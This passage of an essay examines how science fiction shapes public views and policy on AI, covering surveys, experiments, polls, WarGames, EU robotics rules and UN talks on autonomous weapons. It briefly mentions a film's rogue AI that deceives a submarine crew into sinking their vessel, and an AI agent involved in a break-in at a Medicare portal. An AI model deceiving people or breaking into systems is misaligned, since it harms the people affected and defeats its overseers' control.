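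In the survey, 560 people said they got information about AI from entertainment and 572 said they got it from the news, and many named both. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace human jobs, with odds 1.39 times as high, but people who named the news had odds 1.45 times as high. (The odds are the number of people who hold a belief divided by the number who don't.)

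Whether people found the portrayals realistic mattered more, though in an unexpected way. The percentages below come from the counts printed in the paper.

| Belief about real AI | Among people who find AI in entertainment realistic | Among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It could carry out surveillance | 45% | 59% |
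| Optimistic about its future | 83% | 64% |

The paper reports a statistically significant difference on AI taking over the world, but a standard test on the printed counts suggests the difference isn't significant. If the groups didn't differ, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in five. The differences on jobs, surveillance and optimism are much larger, and people who trust the films are less worried on all three. They may be thinking of films like *Her*, which more than half of respondents rated realistic, rather than the *Terminator* series, which only 35% did. Beliefs about AI may also shape how people see the films, since someone who already expects to befriend an AI may find *Her* realistic for that reason.

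### The imagination gap

Fiction might limit what people can imagine without changing what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) investigated this by interviewing 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and 30 in 2024–25. Each student described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately said what they thought would probably happen.

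The students described bad futures easily, often by referring to a film. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, mentioning things like better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes, and only a few drew on fiction. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". They worry that people who can't describe a future they want will find it hard to work towards one.

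Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Yet few took the films as forecasts. Six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems and typically put its disasters 100 to 200 years away. A few liked AI better because the films seemed so unfair to it. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may also dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

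These interviews covered a small group of educated young people, so they can't be used to estimate the size of an effect or the views of any population. The interviewers also asked about "robots and artificial intelligence" together, which would have brought robots to mind. A larger problem is that the interviews included no comparison subject. People might find it just as hard to describe a wonderful future for cities or farming, because disasters make better stories on any subject. The interviews are good evidence that people take words and plots from films when they talk about AI, but much weaker evidence that films make hopeful futures hard to describe.

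### Why fans are a poor test

Comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't can give the wrong answer about fiction's effect, even in a large, careful survey, because fans differ from other people to begin with. Many enjoy new technology, and that may be why they watch.

Suppose 40% of people who never watch science fiction fear AI. Fans are keener on technology, so only 25% of them would fear it without the films, but the films raise that to 30%. A survey would find fans ten percentage points less likely to fear AI than everyone else, and the films would seem to reduce fear even though they had increased it.

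The best-known study of film robots and older people, *The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016), found that people who recalled more film robots felt less anxious about robots. Anxiety was also lower among those who remembered sympathetic or human-like robots. The 379 participants were aged 60 to 86 and listed up to three robot films, according to Penn State, the researchers' university. Because this was a survey, it cannot show that the films reduced anxiety. People who like robots may watch more films about them and remember the nicer ones. Every participant also named at least one film, so the study could not compare people who remembered robots with people who remembered none.

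Other surveys have found mixed results. In *Artists or art thieves?*, a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art, but also more likely to believe that it would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. A general interest in the subject could explain both findings.

Interviewing the same people twice is a better method, because it measures how each person's opinion changes. Brewer and colleagues contacted their participants again after six months, and 1,205 responded. The amount of science fiction people watched did not predict overall change in their support for AI, but how often they followed technology news did. Those who followed it almost daily became about 0.3 points more favourable on a five-point scale, relative to those who rarely did.

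Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Heavier viewing went with growing support among people who also followed technology news, but with falling support among those who often talked about technology with friends and family. These effects were small, and six months is a short time to look for the influence of stories that many participants had known since childhood.

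All of these comparisons could also make the effect of fiction look smaller than it is, because people who don't watch science fiction are still exposed to it. They pick up the plot of *The Terminator* from jokes and conversation, as the student who had not seen the film did.

### Experiments with film robots

Random assignment deals with the differences between fans and other people, since each group should contain about as many fans as any other. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used this method to study 1,000 Americans' opinions on autonomous weapons. Half the participants first said which science fiction films and series they had seen, then answered questions about the weapons. The other half answered the questions about the weapons first. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots"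 affected the answers. They summarised the results on Good Authority, a political science website.

Neither the reminder of films nor the label changed opinion overall. People who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, and the difference was larger when the questions about films came first. Because the order of the questions was random, that larger difference is some evidence that fiction affects its keenest viewers. But these viewers were a small part of the sample, and their greater opposition in general could reflect the sort of people they are rather than the films they have seen.

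An earlier survey also found no effect from the label. Carpenter concluded from it that campaigners were expressing a fear people already had, not creating one. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was strongest among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the military. These are not the groups most likely to mistake fiction for fact.

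Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested pictures. They randomly divided 1,936 American adults among four sets of images:

- no image
- an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo
- two friendly real robots
- a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film

Each person also saw either no comment on AI, a sentence about its benefits, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both sentences. They then said how much they supported developing, funding and banning AI.

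The pictures alone had no clear effect, while the text alone had a small one, with average support of 2.59 out of 4 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the warning. Pictures did matter in combination with text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when people saw the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when they saw the warning with the film villains. Those two groups saw different words as well as different pictures, so the villains account for only part of the gap.

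Editors may strengthen a warning about the dangers of AI by putting a picture of a Terminator above the article. The same picture above a story about a new translation program would probably change few opinions about AI.

These experiments tested brief reminders on people who had already been exposed to such films for years, so they can't show how that earlier exposure affected people's opinions. A stronger test would randomly assign people to watch different series for several months, then measure their opinions again long after the last episode.

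### Blame for advanced-looking machines

Beliefs about robots could also affect whom people hold responsible when a robot kills someone. Dawtry and Callan (2023) report three experiments on this in *Hazardous machinery*.

In the first experiment, 145 people read short accounts of accidents, such as a factory worker impaled by a metal rod. Some versions called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and others called it a "machine", with every other detail the same. On a seven-point scale, people blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines. The difference was 0.35 points in a second experiment with 143 people. Participants also thought the robots had more agency, meaning an ability to plan and control what they do, and this accounted for about half of the extra blame. They didn't think either the robots or the machines had feelings.

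The third experiment described a two-legged military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid and killed a girl. Some of the 282 participants were told that the robot had advanced sensors and needed little supervision, while the rest were told that it was simpler.

| Average blame, from 1 to 7 | Simpler robot | More advanced robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
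| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The more advanced robot received more blame for the same death, but the difference was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. In both versions, the people in charge received much more blame than the robot, and the robot's sophistication did not significantly change how much blame they received. The results therefore offer little support for the fear that commanders could escape blame by shifting it to an advanced robot.

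The university's press release was headlined *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024). Both versions of the military robot in the experiment were humanoid, so it tested the effect of the robot's described abilities rather than its shape. The experiment also did not measure the influence of films.

*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, gives more reason to worry about shifting responsibility. In its experiments, people blamed humans and machines according to whether each had broken a rule, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. In Dawtry and Callan's third experiment, people who blamed the robot more also tended to blame the officer less, but the link was weak. The two papers used different stories, so people may trade off blame when they see the human and the machine as alternatives, but not when the human is plainly in charge.

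### Fears since chatbots

More than a billion people now use AI, mostly without encountering a robot. Vicsek and Pinter's later interviews suggest that people draw ideas about AI from this experience as well as from films. Students interviewed in 2024–25 relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought chatbots had shown that the films were exaggerated, while others thought fluent machines made the films more believable.

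Growing familiarity with AI has not made the public calmer about it. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
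| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. The famous films about killer machines were decades old by then, so they can't explain the timing by themselves, but they could have given people a ready way to interpret the new technology.

Other polls show a more recent decline. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, as do nearly half of people under 30. Gallup (2026), which ran that poll with Bentley University, notes that attitudes had improved for two years before this decline. In 2020, Nader and colleagues found that young people were more optimistic than older people, though they asked a different question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports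 that 42% expect AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expect a positive one.

Many of the most common fears about AI have little to do with robots. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, describes a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 70% expected fewer jobs and nearly two-thirds thought AI would worsen education. The poll also found opposition to AI's physical infrastructure, with 65% against an AI data centre in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

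Fear of catastrophe is widespread too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. They worried even more about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking from a separate survey of 2,051 adults that month. Fear of human misuse doesn't fit the usual film plot, in which the machine turns on its makers.

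News is a more likely cause of the recent change than fiction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another September poll, published after warnings from people in the AI industry. Politics also seems to matter, since liberals and conservatives had access to the same films but their levels of worry diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

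None of these polls repeats the open question about what comes to mind, so they show what people fear today but not whether they still picture a robot. The wording of some questions could even help keep that image in people's minds. In a regular survey, YouGov still asks whether "robots" will ever surpass human intelligence (Our World in Data, 2026). A 2023 survey described in the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that a third of people used chatbots at least monthly. "Scary" was still among the words they commonly used about AI, as it had been in the answers from which Cave and colleagues took their title.

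### Japan and the friendly robot

People often explain differences between countries in attitudes to AI by saying that Japanese people grew up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot child, while Americans grew up with the Terminator. Cave and colleagues write that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about the idea of AI as a friend, which worried more British people than it excited. They cite the Royal Society report, which is mainly about the English-speaking West.

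Even a clear difference in attitudes would not show that fiction caused it. Japan also has an ageing population that needs carers, a large robotics industry, and religious traditions that some writers link to greater comfort with lifelike objects. Any of these could encourage both friendly attitudes toward robots and friendly stories about them. To separate the effect of fiction from these other influences, researchers would need to compare Japanese people who grew up with different stories, or track opinion in another country after Japanese series became popular there.

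The difference is also less certain than the stereotype suggests. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries and found that Americans were the most positive about robots, while Japanese participants were less positive than expected. About half the participants came from online groups for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the results don't represent whole countries. They do suggest that Hollywood had not made every American audience hostile to robots.

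Americans are now among the more pessimistic publics about AI, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. In its survey, 35% called AI's present effect on society negative and 10% called it positive. But Hollywood films reach audiences almost everywhere. The students in Budapest named no Hungarian science fiction and took their examples of disaster from the same few American films. If viewers in different countries know the same killer robots and still disagree about AI, something other than those films must account for much of the disagreement.

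## How fiction has entered AI policy

Fiction's influence is easier to trace in policy than in voters' opinions, because governments publish resolutions and speeches, and former officials describe who said what in meetings. In these records, stories enter AI policy in four main ways: films have prompted leaders to ask questions, legislators have borrowed words and principles from novels, campaigners have made their own films, and officials have contrasted real machines with famous fictional ones. A story's appearance in the record doesn't prove that it changed anything, so each case should be compared with what would probably have happened without the story.

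### Two presidents and two films

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager uses a home computer and a telephone line to connect to a military computer, mistakes it for a games company's and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan brought up the film at a White House meeting on 8 June 1983, five days after it opened, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*. The journalist Fred Kaplan said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that the meeting was about something else, but that Reagan put down his notes, described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the head of the armed forces, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think", according to an extract from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* at Barnes & Noble.

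Fifteen months of memos and working groups followed. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) describes as the first White House policy on hacking. The directive called for a coordinated effort to protect the government's communications and computer systems, and gave the National Security Agency a leading role. Congress disliked giving a spy agency so much influence over civilian computers, and in 1987 it gave responsibility for those computers to the National Bureau of Standards.

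Vessey could answer within a week because experts already knew about the problem. *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion, notes that the engineer Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that outsiders could get into networked computers, and that he later advised the film's writers. The film therefore brought an expert's warning to Reagan, who would probably have heard it soon anyway. That summer, investigators caught young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and Congress held hearings about them in September. The film probably brought the directive forward by months or a year or two, which is still a clearer effect than that of any other story in this section.

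WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, has no robot body, and NSDD-145 had nothing to do with robots. In the film, a teenager's break-in nearly causes a war because the military has given the computer control of its missiles. The directive addressed break-ins but not who should launch missiles. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people rather than AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

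A better-known story about Biden is much weaker evidence of a film's influence. In October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. If Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, Reed said, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film. Its villain is the Entity, a rogue, bodiless AI that tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel.

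But Biden's staff had published principles for AI in October 2022, nine months before the film came out. Biden had also joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, and seven companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments nine days after the film's American release. Reed mentioned other influences, including faked pictures of Biden and cloned voices. Biden would almost certainly have issued the order without the film. The anecdote shows only that an aide thought the film was a good way to explain the president's concern to a reporter.

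### Frankenstein and Asimov in the European Parliament

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. The resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, begins with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots. A footnote quotes Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and his later law that forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole.

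The resolution applies Asimov's laws to the people who design, make and operate robots, on the grounds that the laws cannot be converted into machine code. A program that followed the first law would need a definition of harm that allowed a surgeon's cut but not a mugger's, and would have to predict the results of doing nothing. In 2010, experts brought together by British research councils had already replaced the laws with five rules for people. One of these, that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, appears almost word for word in the code of conduct attached to the Parliament's resolution.

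The most disputed passage asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. This was one of six options, alongside compulsory insurance and compensation funds. A robot with this status might hold money in its own name, as a company does. Someone it injured could then claim from the robot without first proving which of the manufacturer, the owner or the person who trained it was at fault. The risk is that a manufacturer could put a little money into the robot's account and avoid paying any more. Elsewhere, the resolution says that for the present, responsibility must lie with a human.

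In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics published an open letter against the proposal to give robots legal status as electronic persons. They wrote that the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and a picture of them distorted by science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. A company, for example, always has people making its decisions.

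The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Instead, the EU adopted a new version of its law on faulty products in 2024. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker of a faulty AI system whether or not the system is built into a machine.

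The resolution would have been much the same without its references to Frankenstein and Asimov. According to the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study of the draft, the legal affairs committee set up its working group in 2015 to deal with legal and ethical questions that robots and AI were already raising. Legal scholars had been discussing legal personality for AI since at least the early 1990s. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a commentary for technology lawyers, fairly mocked the resolution's opening by asking whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislators, but the resolution goes on to discuss practical matters such as insurance, driverless cars and care robots.

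Fiction may have had a more lasting effect by encouraging legislators to think of robots in the first place. The resolution's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which seems to exclude software that people use over the internet. Čapek's and Asimov's robots all have bodies, but commercial robots do too, so nobody can say whether this requirement came from fiction or from real robots.

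### *Slaughterbots* and the talks in Geneva

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the Terminator gave people the wrong idea of an autonomous weapon. In 2017 he helped the Future of Life Institute make *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film in which the weapons are drones rather than androids. A salesman shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm and carries a camera, face-recognition software and a small explosive charge. He says $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists.

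Russell presented the film in Geneva that November at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). Delegates from more than 70 countries were there for the first meeting of a UN expert group on these weapons. Russell told Gizmodo that the technology for weapons of mass destruction was advancing while diplomats still argued about whether machines could truly make decisions.

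In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published a month later, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, called the film very good propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He pointed out that armies were already working on ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also argued that a ban would not prevent terrorists from building their own, and might not even cover drones that pick out victims as precisely as the film's do. Russell and three colleagues replied that the weapons could still kill on a huge scale because one person could launch as many as they could afford.

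Each side has been partly right. Swiss government researchers fired a three-gram charge at a model head in 2018 and concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive, so the film's weapon was physically plausible. In Ukraine, cheap drones have killed very large numbers of people, though people steer most of the drones. Both armies there have also hung nets over roads, the same kind of defence as Scharre's chicken wire. Nobody has yet used swarms of face-recognising drones to massacre civilians.

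The UN talks on autonomous weapons began before *Slaughterbots* was released. Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) describes a 2014 meeting in Geneva where delegates from 87 countries discussed these weapons. Governments created the expert group in 2016. More than two million people had watched the film by the end of 2017, but public attention has limited influence in a forum where any country can block a decision. The institute released a second film, *if human: kill()*, just before the UN's next major conference on these weapons in 2021, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021). That conference produced no rules, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the campaign, called it "a complete failure" in Fortune (2021).

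The talks moved faster in 2026:

- In early September the expert group finished three years of work. news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that 128 states agreed on a text defining the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the group's final report significantly watered down, but counts a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.
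- On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”*.
- On 21 November the Geneva conference agreed to spend two years drawing up a possible agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". The decision doesn't say whether the rules will be binding.

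About 92% of the countries that took part in the October vote supported the resolution, but its opponents could still weaken the decision in Geneva three weeks later. Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute that made *Slaughterbots*, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking "for the 14th year", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The talks would probably have reached much the same point without the film, because drone warfare in Ukraine and pressure from the UN secretary-general gave governments stronger reasons to act. The film may have helped the campaign recruit supporters and donors, but nobody has measured this effect.

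Older films might have made people more receptive to the whole campaign. In a book quoted by ICDS (2018), Scharre wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Charli Carpenter, whose experiment with Kevin Young found no overall effect from reminders of science fiction, doubts that films are the main cause. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) points out that American films and series portray armed robots in many ways, so the popularity of the robot uprising story needs explaining. She argues that it caught on because people were already uneasy about machines that decide to kill.

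### Skynet as a contrast

Officials who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons also use the *Terminator* films. In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, accused activists of using images of Skynet to "short-circuit debate". He then listed weapons that already act by themselves, including mines that listen for submarines, drones that fly down an enemy radar's beam, and a naval gun that shoots at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could. He wrote that no disaster had followed when militaries adopted these weapons, and that the world was "hardly now on an inexorable slippery slope" to Skynet.

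Ford's examples are real and show that autonomy is not new, but almost any weapon looks modest compared with Skynet. A treaty's supporters can accept a naval gun that fires at missiles over open sea and still object to a drone that hunts for people in a town. Ford also concedes that context matters a great deal, which is close to what many supporters say.

Ford's description of the activists is less accurate. Carpenter says in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that journalists and independent bloggers, not the campaign groups, did most of the science fiction framing. Her later study, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), drew on interviews with leading campaigners and observation at their events. Some of the imagery came from invited experts, one of whom, Carpenter reports, opened his slides at the UN with a picture from *Terminator 2*. But the campaign did choose the name "killer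 robots", so Ford has some grounds for complaint.

In *Machine guardians* (2024), the international security scholars Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode looked for subtler borrowing. They identified the stories about intelligent machines in the first two *Terminator* films, then searched for them in the papers that the United States submitted to the UN talks between 2014 and 2022. They found hopeful ones, in which autonomous weapons protect people, carry out their commanders' intentions and use force with superhuman accuracy. The reprogrammed android in *Terminator 2* likewise shields a boy, obeys him, and shoots up a row of police cars without killing anyone.

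Watts and Bode conclude that because the films contain a guardian as well as a killer, either side can use them. The resemblance doesn't show that American diplomats took their arguments from a film. Officials were already praising the precision of guided bombs during the Gulf War of 1991, the year *Terminator 2* came out, so the United States would probably have submitted much the same papers without the film.

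American defence officials have also used the Terminator to argue for moving faster. Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, asking how the country should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make quicker decisions, even bad ones. General Paul Selva spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the difficulty of knowing what an armed and intelligent machine would do. People have therefore used the same film character to warn against the weapons, to reassure others about them and to argue for competing for them. Because the character suits such different arguments, officials are more likely to use it to illustrate a position they already hold than to arrive at a new one.

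Reynolds mainly objects that talk of Terminators draws attention away from software that sorts data and helps officers choose targets. Three years before the Minab strike, he named Project Maven as an example.

### Rules by form and rules by capability

A law can apply to a machine because of its form, such as its weight or legs, or because of what it can do. EU law already covered many robots by product type before the 2017 resolution. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* lists rules for machinery, general product safety, medical devices and civil aviation. The table compares some current and proposed rules.

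| Rules | What decides whether they apply | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ISO standard for walking robots | Whether the robot needs active control to balance | A humanoid on a stable wheeled base |
| EU and American rules for small civil drones | Mainly the drone's weight and where it flies | A very light drone that someone has armed |
| American crash reports for self-driving cars | Whether software was driving or assisting | Harm without a crash, such as blocking a fire engine |
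| EU AI Act | What the AI is for, and how much computing trained the largest models | Military systems, which the act excludes |
| Proposed rules on autonomous weapons | Whether the weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Software that recommends targets to people |

Physical form is a good guide to some dangers. A heavy drone does more damage than a light one if it falls, so sorting drones by weight makes sense for accidents, but much less for attacks. Under European drone rules alone, the drone in *Slaughterbots* would belong in the lightest class, below 250 grams, where the requirements are least strict. Other laws forbid private citizens to fit explosives to it.

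Rules based on an AI's physical form would miss some harms, most clearly a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal. The OpenAI agent involved had no body, so even a strict law covering humanoids, vehicles and drones would not have applied to it. The register of smart robots that the European Parliament called for in 2017 would probably not have listed it either.

Rules based on capability can also miss things if they describe the wrong capability. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which ASIL's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* also gives, doesn't require a robot body, so it covers drones, submarines and androids. But it leaves out the software used before the Minab strike, because people approved the targets and launched the missiles. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists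 such targeting and decision-support platforms among the AI systems armed forces already use, and says existing models of regulation were not designed for the problems of modern AI.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy under Biden, discusses these risks with Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Schneider sums up the real danger as less about killer drones than about "generals over-trusting their dashboards". Ford's paper supports the same concern, although he uses the argument to defend autonomy. He describes a fighter pilot who makes the final decision to fire but relies on software for nearly everything known about the target and cannot independently check that information. A rule based only on whether a person gave the order would treat that pilot as being in full control. A better rule would also take into account what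 information the person had, where it came from and how much time there was to question it.

Capability is harder to inspect than form. An official can weigh a drone in seconds, but a software update may let a drone that once needed a pilot choose its own targets. Ford raises this problem for any treaty. If a weapon has a radio link to its operator, an inspector would have to understand its software to know whether a person was really making the decisions. Governments will probably need rules based on form for hazards such as falls and collisions, and rules based on capability for decisions that could hurt people at a distance.

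The Parliament's resolution asked for special attention to the emotional bonds that children, elderly people and disabled people might form with robots. Since then, many people have become attached to chatbots, which have no body, so a rule limited to human-shaped robots would not cover most of these attachments.

### Stories as rehearsal

The case for using fiction in policy is that a story can show better than a list of risks how a technology, a law and ordinary people might affect each other. In 2019, the French defence ministry hired science fiction writers to imagine threats that its planners might overlook. Even Reynolds, who worries about references to the Terminator in Pentagon speeches, thinks fictional scenarios can help analysts break habits of thought.

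Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, tried to improve the stories available about AI. They interviewed technologists, writers and other experts, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent science fiction stories about AI. They then commissioned six new stories about intelligence and justice, each with a response essay, which the online magazine Slate published in 2019 and 2020. They found that people struggle to say where a machine's intelligence begins and ends or how far the machine acts for itself, and that this makes AI hard to govern. They argue that framing AI better could improve both policy and fiction.

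For a 2022 paper, Jennifer Chubb and colleagues interviewed scholars who study the future of AI. The scholars thought familiar stories, which mostly present AI as either a threat or a cure for everything, mislead the public and crowd out accounts of how people live with the technology. They wanted more realistic stories from a wider range of storytellers.

The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* defends familiar images, citing research suggesting that a picture of the Terminator is a good way to interest people in policy on autonomous weapons. That may well be true, but interesting people in a debate does not necessarily help them decide it.

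None of these projects tested whether officials who read a good story make better decisions. In a simple experiment, researchers could give some officials a short story about a proposed system and others a plain memo with the same facts, then count the serious problems each group identified. The officials would also have to say how they would check whether each problem was real, since a gripping story can make an unlikely event seem probable.

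*WarGames* worked well by that standard because it led to a question that Vessey could investigate and answer. Few studios would film a story about an update that never reached the right database, though that story would have helped most before the Minab strike.
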